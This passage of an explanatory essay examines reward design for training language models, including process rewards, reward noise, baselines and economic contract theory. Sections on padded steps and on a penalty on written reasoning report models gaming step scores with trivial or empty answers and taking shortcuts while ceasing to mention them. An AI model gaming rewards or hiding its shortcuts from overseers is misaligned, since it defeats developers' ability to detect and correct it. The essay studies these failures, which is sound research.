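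The benefit of these rewards also depends on how an algorithm uses them. If it credits a step with all the advantages from that step onward, they add up to the result minus the prover's chance of success before the step. As with any potential, REINFORCE then gains no more than it would from an ordinary baseline. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with only its own advantage, multiplied by a weight α, plus the policy's ordinary expected return. This avoids the noise of later steps but gives up the guarantee that a potential provides. In the two-step task, suppose a policy has already learned to finish the new method. It gets credit of 1 − 0.6α for choosing that method and 0.6 for choosing the familiar one, so any weight above two thirds pushes it back to the worse choice. Setlur and colleagues' theory requires that the prover's advantages not conflict too much with the policy's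 own, a condition this prover would fail.

### Step scores learned from final results

Sampling continuations from every step is expensive, and the labels go out of date as the policy changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) introduced PRIME, which learns step scores from nothing more than the final results of the attempts that training produces anyway. The score of a token y_t, in the context s_t, is

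r_t = β log [π_φ(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t)]

where π_φ is a language model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference copy and β sets the scale. PRIME adjusts π_φ so that the sum of these scores over a whole answer predicts whether the answer is correct. The policy then earns the individual scores along with the outcome reward. Compared with the outcome reward alone, PRIME sped up training about 2.5 times and raised the final reward by 6.9 percent. Because the scoring model learns from each new batch, it can also adapt when the policy starts to exploit it.

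The weakness of the approach is that it constrains only the sum of the step scores. Suppose a correct answer has two steps and their scores should sum to 2. Scores of 3 and −1 fit as well as −1 and 3, though the first pair credits the opening step and the second penalises it. Data from other answers narrow the choice, but Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that the remaining freedom often lets the scores reflect formatting and other incidental features that correlate with success.

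To fix this, they train on every partial answer separately. Each partial answer is labelled by whether the full attempt succeeded, not by whether its steps are correct. A partial answer that leads to success in 70 percent of attempts will appear with both labels, and the model learns a score between them. The reward for a token is the change it makes in an unnormalised version of this score. A critic learns from finished episodes in much the same way.

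Gao and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to test how well each method located reasoning mistakes on ProcessBench. A model trained only on the sums scored 25.4 out of 100, and Gao and colleagues' model scored 39.1, on a measure that combines the rates of missed errors and false alarms. The benefit for the policy was smaller. With GRPO, average accuracy over eight attempts per problem was 14.0 percent using scores from a comparable sum-trained model and 16.3 percent using scores from the new model. Accuracy rose another 0.4 points when training also updated likely alternatives to each token, which the scoring model allows without extra attempts.

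Step scores of this kind add up to the scoring model's rating of the finished answer, which may not match the real result. A policy can therefore gain from text that the model scores too highly, and updating the model only limits how long this can continue.

### Padded steps and empty answers

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task well. How a policy hacks step scores depends on how the algorithm combines them. The table applies four common rules for combining scores to four invented solutions. The honest solution has ten steps that each score 0.95. The flawed solution has an error at one step, which scores 0.10. The padded solution adds ten trivial steps to the flawed one, each scoring 0.99. The last is a one-line reply that states something true and stops.

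| Solution | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 10 steps | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Flawed, 10 steps | 8.65 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Flawed and padded, 20 steps | 18.55 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| One true line | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the sum, padding the flawed solution gives it the highest score of the four. The average also rewards padding, but less strongly. The product and the minimum both penalise the error, but the product scores the one-line reply above the honest solution, and the minimum scores them equally. This can happen even if the process reward model makes no mistakes, because every trivial step is correct.

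*Stop Summation* (2025) documents behaviour of this kind in real training runs. Some models wrote about how they would approach a problem without solving it, and others gave a single step or an irrelevant, nearly empty reply. The paper attributes this to the usual practice of crediting each reasoning step with the sum of the scores that follow. Its method, PURE, uses the lowest of those scores instead. Training with the sum collapsed almost from the start, while training with the minimum matched the accuracy of outcome-only rewards in about 30 percent of the training steps. Also checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems reduced the hacking further and produced the best model.

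In similar experiments, *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained a policy directly on combined step scores. The scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. The product of the step scores separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH problems, but on DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, many correct solutions got low scores. Training moves a policy towards texts whose scores are too high, whereas ranking is affected only by the scoring errors that happen to occur among the candidates.

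The best-known decision against process reward models came from DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that developed GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* had found step scores better than outcome scores for a small model. But in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts at large-scale training and gave three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to check, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect in bulk. And a policy will learn to exploit a learned reward model, so the developer has to keep retraining it, which takes computing power and complicates the training system. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking answers and guiding search, but thought their advantage in training was too small to justify the extra computation.

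DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with rule-based rewards for correct final answers and for following a simple format, raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. This is strong evidence that step scores are unnecessary when a capable model can solve some of its problems, but weaker evidence about long tasks with rare successes, where outcome-only learning has the most trouble. DeepSeek's objections about labels and reward hacking also apply less to rewards for progress, because any false gain along the way cancels out of the total once the final result is scored.

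### Letting the final check take priority

Agrawal and colleagues' own method, VeriGate, uses step scores from a process reward model only when every attempt in a group fails, because outcome rewards then provide no learning signal. If the group includes both successes and failures, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO. It also ignores the step scores when every attempt succeeds.

After a switch, each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores in the same attempt. VeriGate subtracts the group's average from these sums and divides by their standard deviation, so a policy gains nothing by raising all the sums by the same amount or multiplying them all by the same factor. Agrawal and colleagues report that the method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by about 20 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by about 12 percent for one with 7 billion.

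This protection does not cover padding, because extra steps raise the sums of some attempts more than others. Suppose two attempts fail, one with five steps and one with ten, and the process reward model scores every step 0.8. The sums run from 4.0 down to 0.8 in the short attempt and from 8.0 down to 0.8 in the long one, and their average over all fifteen steps is 3.73. Before the division, the average credit per step is therefore +0.67 in the long attempt and −1.33 in the short one, even though every step has the same score.

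The other limitation is that the switch to learned scores happens often, because the outcome check has priority only on problems the policy sometimes solves. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt on 46 percent of MATH problems and 83 percent of DAPO-MATH problems. One epoch of GRPO lowered these figures only to 40 and 78 percent. On a hard dataset, the learned scores would therefore control most of the training, and they are least reliable on the problems where every attempt fails.

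### A comparison in a small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, scored steps with a program rather than a learned model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and five attempts per question. The data set includes worked solutions, so the program could compare each calculation in an attempt with those in the reference solution. The process reward was the fraction of steps that matched, with a penalty for attempts more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Three other runs mixed the two rewards.

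The table gives accuracy on all 1,319 test questions. Palandye and colleagues report the other two measures for only four of the models, using 45 questions.

| Reward | Accuracy | Share of attempts with valid reasoning | Difference in length from the reference, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 0.56 | 3.0 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.6 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – | – |
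| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.5 |

The process-only model got the most answers right, beating the outcome-only model by 10 points. It also had the least valid reasoning and strayed furthest from the length of the reference solutions, despite the penalty. Among the trained models, only the mixture with 10 percent outcome reward improved the validity of the reasoning, although Palandye and colleagues summarise process rewards as improving it. GPT-4o, which they used to classify errors, often found contradictions in the process-only model's long solutions. The samples are small (0.22 is 10 of 45 solutions and 0.40 is 18), so the difference between the models with those two scores could be due to chance.

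Uesato and colleagues found nearly the reverse with a much larger model, where step feedback improved the reasoning but made little difference to the answers. They also used a different kind of reward, based on human judgements of whether the reasoning was sound, while the matching program checks only whether certain numbers appear.

The experiment also doesn't show that finer credit assignment helped, because the program combined the matches into one number per attempt and GRPO gave every token in the attempt the same credit. The gain more likely came from partial credit, which makes a weak model's five attempts differ in reward more often. The references also supplied extra information, since they contain every intermediate result. The 10-point gain is untested in larger models, which would often reach the right answer unaided, and few real tasks come with a reference solution for each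 problem.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Process rewards can also be negative. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without solving the task as intended, such as writing code that recognises the test cases. The run did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the measurements in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

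During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

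In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, stopped the model from mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

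Shortcuts that worked were still rewarded for their outcome, and the penalty applied to talking about them. The highest-reward policy was therefore to take the shortcut without explaining it. The developers also lost one of the easiest ways to notice a shortcut, which is to see it discussed openly.

### What the step rewards add up to

You can tell whether a process reward estimates future success or rewards a style of work by adding up the step rewards over an episode and checking what the total depends on.

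| Step reward | What the total depends on |
|---|---|
| Change in the chance of success, ending with the real result | The result, apart from a constant |
| Chance of success after each step | Promising positions, counted repeatedly |
| Scores learned from final results, as in PRIME | A learned model's opinion of the answer |
| Marks for correct steps | How many steps, or what share of them, the grader approves |
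| Penalty for mentioning shortcuts | Which words the policy writes |

Only the first row is purely an estimate of success. An error in that estimate, like a bad potential, can slow learning but gives the policy no lasting reason to prefer worse results. PRIME's scores come close to this as long as the learned model's estimates track the real results. The second row turns estimates of success into a reward for staying where success looks likely. Marks for correct steps and penalties on words make the reward depend on how the policy does the work, even when the marks are accurate and help it learn.

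A developer can deliberately reward sound reasoning because it is part of the desired result, which is a different reason from wanting the policy to learn faster. Uesato and colleagues gave education as a case where reasoning errors matter in themselves. A tutoring program that reaches the right answer through bad algebra has failed at part of its job.

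## What reward noise does to the policy that is learned

Process rewards can reduce noise, but most of them also change what the policy learns to do. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the noise does. One possible view is that noise only slows learning. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia et al., 2014) describes the standard method as risk-neutral because it maximises only the expected reward. Nothing in the method corresponds to the risk premium in a wage contract. The risk-neutrality of the objective doesn't settle whether a learning system has experiences, or whether anything can be good or bad for it.

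Training can, however, fail to produce the policy that its objective favors. Some algorithms designed only to maximize average reward learn to avoid risk, or settle permanently on a poor action, because of bad luck early in training.

### An algorithm that learns to avoid risk

Suppose lever A always pays 0, while lever B pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, so both pay 0 on average. The common ε-greedy algorithm records the average payoff from each lever so far. In each round, it pulls the lever with the higher average with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks a lever at random. Although this rule doesn't refer to risk, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) proved in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that if ε shrinks to zero slowly enough that exploration never stops, the probability of pulling lever A approaches 1.

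The cause is uneven sampling. At ε = 0.1, the algorithm pulls lever B in 95 percent of rounds while B's average is above zero, but in only 5 percent while it is below. After a lucky run, B's average soon falls back because the algorithm keeps pulling B, but correcting an unlucky run takes about 19 times as many rounds.

For a fixed ε, we can work out how strong the effect is. Let X be the total payoff from lever B so far. Each pull is as likely to raise X as to lower it, so X averages zero over many repetitions of the whole experiment. But X moves more often while it is positive, so its positive values tend to be larger. For the average to be zero, X must therefore be positive less often. In the long run, the probability that X is positive is

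1 / (1 + √((2 − ε)/ε))

This is 19 percent at ε = 0.1, 7 percent at ε = 0.01 and less than 1 percent at ε = 0.0001.

The theorem assumes that one of the best actions has a fixed payoff and that the others have symmetric payoffs. In simulations, the algorithm also avoided risk when payoffs were asymmetric. When even the safest good action had a somewhat random payoff, the algorithm still preferred it, but less strongly. If the risky action has a higher average payoff, the algorithm eventually finds it, but the bias can last a long time. Haupt and Narayanan give the example of a lender whose algorithm rejects applicants with variable credit histories, although they are as likely to repay as others. The lender then collects little data that could correct the mistake.

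Haupt and Narayanan analyse two corrections. The first divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the algorithm chose that action. At ε = 0.1, the algorithm pulls lever B a nineteenth as often when B is out of favour as when it is in favour, but the variance of each reweighted payoff is then 19 times as large. X therefore moves equally fast on both sides of zero, and each lever gets half of the pulls. The proof requires ε to shrink more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, and covers only two actions. The correction failed in a simulation with three. Dividing by the full probability instead would make the payoff estimates unbiased, but it would overcorrect and make the algorithm favour risk.

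The other correction is optimism. It adds a bonus to each action's average,

ρ √(log t / N)

where N is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the action and ρ sets the size of the bonus. After 10,000 rounds with ρ = 2, an action with 100 trials gets a bonus of 0.61, and one with 5,000 trials gets 0.09. The algorithm therefore returns to actions that it gave up after a few bad results. With a large enough ρ, this restores risk neutrality for any number of equally good actions. A value of 0.02 was too small in the simulations.

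### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), who study organisations, had already described the same bias in people and firms in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. They showed that repeating whatever has worked creates a bias against both risky and unfamiliar options. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, but the learner also persists longer with options that really are bad.

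James March showed with simulations in 1996 that this kind of learning can produce either caution or risk-seeking, and *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) turned the idea into a formal theory. Even under an optimal learning policy, a risk-neutral person can come to prefer a sure thing to an equally good gamble, because at some point further trials are likely to lose more than they gain. The opposite can happen if the gamble usually pays well but occasionally pays very badly, because a short trial will probably miss the bad outcomes. Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if a learner only takes smaller samples of options that look worse, rather than giving them up completely.

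How strong the effect is depends on how the learner uses its experience. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, consider a safe option that pays 1 and a risky one that pays 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. After each payoff, the learner moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards it. A second number, β, sets how strictly its choices follow the estimates. In the long run, the learner favours the worse, safe option if

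α(β + 1) > 2

This happens when β is above 3 if α = 0.5, and above 19 if α = 0.1. A learner that averages over more experience can therefore follow its estimates more strictly without getting trapped.

Evidence from experiments with people is mixed. In Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (2009), 42 students chose 400 times between a sure 3 points and an 80 percent chance of 4 points, and had to learn the payoffs from experience. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, but they chose it only 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. Fujikawa attributes the result to the hot stove effect offsetting a tendency to give rare bad outcomes too little weight. But Biele, Erev and Ert found in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* that the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk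 when the payoff probabilities changed over time.

The effect also complicates the comparison with workers. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* describes how one devastating loss can lead even a risk-neutral founder to choose paid employment over starting another company. Denrell (2008), in *Organizational risk taking*, similarly explains patterns in firms' risk-taking by assuming only that firms avoid activities that have gone badly. Cautious behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a worker dislikes risk, because a risk-neutral worker (r = 0) could turn down commission pay after one bad year.

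### Committing to an action too early

Policy-gradient methods also learn from data that their own choices determine, although they don't keep a table of average payoffs. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied the consequences in a task with one action that always earns 1 and another that always earns 0, so the only randomness is in which action the policy samples. They used the *natural policy gradient*, which in this task divides each update by the probability of the chosen action.

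Suppose the baseline is −1, which has the same effect as rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline. Both actions then have positive scores, so whichever one the policy samples becomes more likely. If the policy starts with even odds and uses a step size of 0.5, three wrong choices in a row reduce the probability of the right action from 50 percent to 27, then 16, then 9 percent. The policy has about a 24 percent chance of never sampling the right action, however long it trains. In Chung and colleagues' simulations, 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs ended on the wrong action at three increasingly large step sizes.

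Lower variance does not always prevent a policy from settling on a suboptimal action. Variance grows with the squared distance from the minimum-variance baseline, so raising or lowering the baseline by 1/2 from that point adds the same amount of noise. Chung and colleagues tested both changes on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the worthless action about 88 percent of the time. Every run with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the action worth 0.7. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also got stuck on a suboptimal action.

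The sign of the update explains this. If the baseline is below 0.7, sampling the second-best action makes it more likely. If the baseline is between 0.7 and 1, sampling any action makes the best action more likely. Chung and colleagues prove that a baseline in this range leads to the best policy with probability 1 in this example, despite its higher variance, while the minimum-variance baseline can fail.

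A similar pattern appeared in a longer task, in which an agent crosses a grid of four rooms. Goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 are in the nearby rooms, and a goal worth 1 is in the furthest room. With the baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance level, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines kept its behaviour varied for longer and led to higher returns, although the policy did not fully settle on the best route.

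*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains why the usual baseline, the policy's expected reward, protects against early commitment to one action. If the policy happens to sample the same action many times in a row without a baseline, the probability of sampling anything else shrinks exponentially. The sum of these probabilities over an endless run is finite, so there is a nonzero chance that the policy never samples another action. With the expected reward as the baseline, the probability shrinks no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the policy is certain to sample another action eventually.

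The baseline slows the commitment because a policy that nearly always takes one action has an expected reward close to that action's reward, so the difference between the two, which drives the update, approaches zero. Mei and colleagues prove that with the baseline and a suitable step size, the natural policy gradient converges to the best action with probability 1. The variance of its updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so variance reduction can't explain why the baseline helps.

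### Narrower outputs and unstable training

RLOO and GRPO subtract an estimate of the expected reward for each question, so language models trained with them have some of this protection. Their outputs can still become less varied for reasons unrelated to reward noise. *DAPO* reported in 2025 that the answers sampled for some questions became nearly identical during standard training, and attributed this partly to the limit on how far one update can change the policy. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Relaxing the upper limit kept the outputs more varied.

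Maximising the expected reward can also narrow the outputs even without noise. Suppose a policy gives two equally correct answers to a question 30 and 10 percent of the time, and a single wrong answer the other 60 percent. If each answer has its own parameter, the exact gradient for a correct answer is proportional to its current probability, so the more common correct answer gains faster. By the time the policy is right 95 percent of the time, the ratio between the two correct answers has grown from 3:1 to about 11:1.

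Sampling noise can narrow the outputs further. Suppose only the two correct answers remain, so the exact gradient is zero. Plain REINFORCE still makes whichever answer it samples more likely, so the policy changes at random. It changes more slowly when one answer dominates, so over a long run it spends most of its time strongly favoring one answer, much as lever B's total stayed below zero for a long time. Subtracting the expected reward of 1 stops these random changes. GRPO also stops them, because every advantage in an entirely correct group is zero.

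A loss of variety is therefore weak evidence that noise has damaged a policy. Training collapse, which *The Optimal Token Baseline* links to high variance, is stronger evidence, but rare actions can also destabilise training even when the reward is perfectly accurate.

### When training stops early

Proofs that a policy will eventually become optimal are little help to a developer who runs out of compute first. In the hundred-choice example, suppose the developer has enough compute for 100 episodes of random answers, estimates all the slopes from them, and then fixes each choice at the answer indicated by its estimated slope.

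| Feedback | Expected score after 100 episodes | Expected score after 400 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Total score, no baseline | 54 | 58 |
| Total score, baseline of 50 | 84 | 98 |
| Reward for each choice | 100 | 100 |

The noise here lowers the average score, which is what a risk-neutral objective measures. Part of this drop is due to REINFORCE, because a better algorithm could recover all the answers from the same totals by solving the linear equations.

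Mei and colleagues give a more extreme example. In a simulation with 20 actions, the best action had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second best about 0.95. Individual rewards for the best action were about 3 above or below its average. The policy started out choosing the second-best action 88 percent of the time, and it took about 8 million updates to escape. Their theorem guarantees that it will escape, but a developer who stopped after a million updates would have had the wrong policy. Here that would have lowered the average reward by only 0.02, but the loss could be larger in other problems because the theorem doesn't limit how much worse the second-best action can be.

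### Objectives that penalise variance

A developer may want a policy whose results are steady as well as good. One common way to ask for this is to replace the expected return with

F = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the return and β is now a number that sets the attitude to risk. As β approaches zero, F becomes the ordinary expected return. When β is very negative, F is close to the worst possible return. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, note that for returns with a normal distribution,

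F = E(R) + ½ β Var(R)

With β = −r, this is the wage model's expected pay minus its risk premium.

They also give a simple way to learn such values. An ordinary critic adjusts its prediction in proportion to its error, δ. Their version multiplies each adjustment by

2 / (1 + exp(−βδ))

At β = −2, a result that is 1 worse than predicted has a weight of 1.76, and one that is 1 better has a weight of 0.24. Predictions therefore settle below the average, and further below it when results vary more. The method gives exactly F only when results are normally distributed. In a test with uniformly distributed results, the learned values differed from F but still rose with β.

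The earlier policy, which passes all the checks on half of its attempts and none on the rest, has a value of 0.28 at β = −2 instead of 0.5, so training would favor a policy that passes 30 percent of the checks every time. To match a policy that always passes half of the checks, the all-or-nothing policy would have to succeed on 73 percent of its attempts, and the extra 23 percentage points are a true risk premium.

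When the objective penalises variance in reward, noisy outcomes count against a policy even after it has learned everything it can. Developers usually add this penalty to get steadier results. Rewarding only the steps would follow the economists' remedy of paying for inputs, as a salary does to protect a worker's income from luck. But it would remove bad outcomes from the reward without preventing them, and the policy would lose its incentive to avoid them.

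## Whether slower learning justifies rewarding the steps

When rewards depend on noisy outcomes, an employer has to pay workers a premium for bearing the risk, and a developer has to run more training episodes. Economists and machine-learning researchers have studied these effects separately, so this comparison is an inference from their two models, not a published result.

In the wage example, a worker with r = 2 who keeps a third of the outcome needs a risk premium of 1/9 in every period. The premium doesn't shrink with experience, because the worker already knows how to do the job, or with time, because luck accumulates in pay. Over ten periods with independent luck, total pay has ten times the variance and requires ten times the premium. The employer can reduce the premium by lowering the share k. Going from full outcome pay to a one-third share cuts the premium from 1 to 1/9, while effort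 falls only to a third of its previous level.

A learning algorithm averages out luck over many episodes, so it needs more episodes when rewards are noisier. In the hundred-choice task, estimating each slope takes about 400 episodes from the total score with a baseline, and 4 with a separate reward for each choice. The developer runs the other 396 episodes only during training. If the trained policy then performs a million tasks, they add 0.04 percent to the number of episodes run. Real episodes take far more resources than a hundred coin flips, and the developer has to run the extra ones again for each new model, but using the model doesn't require any more of them.

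Lowering k doesn't help the developer, because multiplying every reward by k scales the slope and its noise alike. GRPO removes k when it divides by the standard deviation. The reward's scale does matter if the objective has another term, such as a penalty for drifting from the original model. A smaller k then keeps the policy closer to its starting point, but it limits useful learning as well as the effects of luck.

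### Which signals are worth having

Part of the economists' reasoning does carry over. Suppose an employer sees the result, x, and could also see a second signal, y. Holmström's informativeness principle states that basing pay on y as well improves the contract if, and only if, y reveals something about the worker's action that x does not. The signal is worthless if the joint probability of x and y splits into

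f(x, y | a) = g(x | a) h(y | x)

where a is the worker's effort. The last factor doesn't contain a, so an employer who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y.

Holmström illustrates this with insurance against break-ins. The owner's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much damage it causes. A break-in is therefore evidence about the precautions, so the owner should pay a deductible. The amount of damage adds no evidence, so the insurer should cover the rest of the loss.

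Holmström shows that an informative signal remains useful however noisy it is. In the wage example, the best contract produces a surplus of 1/(2(1 + rV)), where V is the variance of the performance measure. If pay depends on the result alone, V is 1 and the surplus is 0.167. Averaging the result with an independent, equally noisy measure of effort halves V and raises the surplus to 0.25. If the added measure instead has a variance of 100, it still raises the surplus from 0.167 to 0.168, provided the contract gives it a suitably small weight.

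The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences remarks that the principle "relies on statistical considerations only", without reference to anyone's preferences. Those considerations determine which signals are informative, but the value of that information to the employer still depends on risk aversion, as in the risk-sharing argument. With no risk aversion (r = 0), even a perfect measure of effort adds nothing, as in the franchise contract.

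A learning system uses the same statistics differently. Holmström finds it surprising that the best contract treats results as evidence about effort, since the employer in his model already knows how much effort the contract will induce. A training algorithm, however, does have to infer which actions mattered. An informative signal about a step is therefore valuable even when r = 0, and its value is the number of episodes it saves.

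### Filtering out shared luck

A signal can also help by revealing luck. A colleague's sales show whether the market was good, even though they contain no direct evidence of how hard a salesperson worked. Suppose that 0.8 of the variance in the wage example comes from the market and 0.2 from luck that affects only one worker. Subtracting the average result of many colleagues leaves a variance of 0.2. The best share then rises from 0.33 to 0.71, and the surplus from 0.17 to 0.36.

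Group baselines in reinforcement learning work the same way, with the difficulty of the question as the shared luck. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that a baseline that depends on the answer being judged can lead to a worse policy. GRPO's baseline depends on that answer only mildly. The same dependence arises in wages when an employer compares each of eight workers with an average that includes the worker's own result. An extra sale raises that average by an eighth of a sale, so the worker keeps 7/8 of the incentive. GRPO shrinks the expected gradient by the same factor when it samples eight answers per question.

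Employers often fail to filter out luck. The Academy cites a 2001 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, which found that many chief executives were paid for luck, and that companies with a dominant shareholder filtered out more of it. Filtering can also do harm. Holmström notes that workers may stop cooperating or may collude when their employer compares them with one another. Removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay could distort their investment decisions.

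A group baseline avoids the problems of cooperation and collusion as long as the attempts run separately. One attempt can't interfere with another, and the algorithm treats the baseline as a fixed number when it calculates the update, so training doesn't reward the policy for making its other attempts worse.

### Using a signal without paying for it

In the wage model, an employer can benefit from a signal only by making pay depend on it. Real employers can also use signals to coach workers, but the worker in the model already knows what to do. A developer can use a signal to work out which steps deserve credit without changing the reward.

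Suppose successful engineers usually reproduce a bug before they fix it. If their employer pays a bonus for each reproduction, they have a reason to record trivial ones. A developer training an agent can instead include in the critic's input whether the agent has reproduced the bug. The step then earns credit if it makes success more likely. If the agent starts to fake reproductions, the fakes may earn credit for a while, but they never add to the return. Because reproductions no longer predict success, the credit disappears as the critic learns from new outcomes.

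This difference matters because basing pay on an informative measure can backfire. The Academy points out that the advice to use every informative measure applies only when effort has a single dimension. When a job has several parts, it may be best to ignore some measures, because rewarding them draws effort away from parts that are harder to measure. In a field experiment in Chinese factories, a bonus for each item produced raised output but lowered quality.

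Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction between contracts and reward shaping in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They study AI agents that belong to different owners, where one party can influence another's agent only by paying for observable outcomes. Reward shaping usually assumes central control over every agent's training. They consider this unrealistic when agents have different owners, but a developer training its own model has that control.

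In their worked example, paying for outcomes also has a cost that doesn't depend on risk aversion. A risk-neutral agent can take a free action, which produces the good outcome 10 percent of the time, or an action that costs it 0.8 and produces the good outcome 90 percent of the time. Payments can't be negative. For a single decision, the smallest payment that makes the costly action worthwhile is 1 for each good outcome, which leaves the agent with 0.1 on average from either action. The employer then pays 0.9 on average for an action that costs the agent 0.8. An employer who could observe the action would save the extra 0.1. A developer doesn't face this cost either, because rewards can be negative and don't cost money.

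### When outcomes are too rare or too expensive

The case for rewarding steps is strongest when outcomes provide almost no information. In the all-or-nothing version of the hundred-choice task, REINFORCE needs about 150,600 episodes to estimate a slope, even when the policy makes each choice correctly 90 percent of the time. In such cases, step rewards can easily work better than outcome-only rewards, even if they are somewhat inaccurate.

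*SEVA* (2026) describes this problem for an agent that checks whether sources support a claim. If only a correct verdict earns a reward, a group of attempts that all reach the same verdict produces no gradient under GRPO. The paper's process reward also scores other parts of the attempt, including its format, so attempts with the same verdict can still earn different rewards. Early in training, the model made format errors 28 percent of the time. At that rate, about 93 percent of groups of eight would contain both correctly and incorrectly formatted attempts.

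A nonzero gradient doesn't guarantee progress on the task. If the attempts differ only in format, the policy learns only about format. The extra rewards improve verdicts only if the parts they score help the policy reach the correct verdict. Demonstrations or easier practice tasks can also help a policy reach its first successes, without permanently changing the reward.

Outcomes can also arrive too late. In Ought's essay *The spectrum* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun describe outcome data as "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather for tasks such as predicting a vaccine's effects over several decades and planning for institutions. No method of credit assignment can use a result that won't exist for 30 years, so a developer has to use judgements of the work itself or of an earlier result that predicts the final one.

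When outcomes are merely expensive, a developer may be able to buy cheaper, noisier labels. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) analyses this choice. If a label costs c and has noise variance σ²(c), a fixed budget buys a number of labels proportional to 1/c, so the noise in their average is proportional to

c σ²(c)

Suppose a label that costs c has a variance of 4(1 − c/10), so labels costing 10 are perfect. With a budget of 100, the average has a variance of 0.036 if labels cost 1 each, 0.10 if they cost 5, and zero if they cost 10. Medium-quality labels are therefore the worst purchase in this example. If even the most expensive labels are noisy, the cheapest can be best. This reasoning ignores the cost of producing the episodes and assumes the labels are correct on average. As the paper stresses, more data can't remove a systematic bias.

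### The break-even point

Step rewards with a small bias can still be better than unbiased outcome rewards when data are limited. The hundred-choice task shows how much data it takes before outcome rewards become the better choice. The size of the bias in that task is invented for illustration.

With the total score and a baseline of 50, one episode's estimate of a slope has a variance of 6.19. With separate rewards and no baseline, the variance is 0.06. Suppose that errors in the separate rewards bias the estimate by 0.05, a fifth of the true slope of 0.25. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and averaging over n episodes reduces only the variance:

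total score: 6.19/n

biased step rewards: 0.05² + 0.06/n

The two are equal when

n = (6.19 − 0.06)/0.05² ≈ 2,450

The biased step rewards give a more accurate estimate than the total score below about 2,450 episodes per update, and a less accurate one above that. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error.

| Episodes per update | Total score | Biased step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
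| 100 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 2,450 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

Halving the bias quadruples the break-even number of episodes. Longer tasks also raise it, because the variance of the outcome-only estimate grows with task length. With 1,000 choices and the same bias, the break-even number is about 25,000 episodes.

The table covers one update at a time, which favours step rewards. Over many updates, the noise partly cancels, but a persistent bias pushes the policy in the same direction each time. If each update uses 8 episodes and the true slope changes little, the total reaches 2,450 episodes after about 306 updates, so a batch that looks far too small for outcome-only learning may be large enough over a whole training run.

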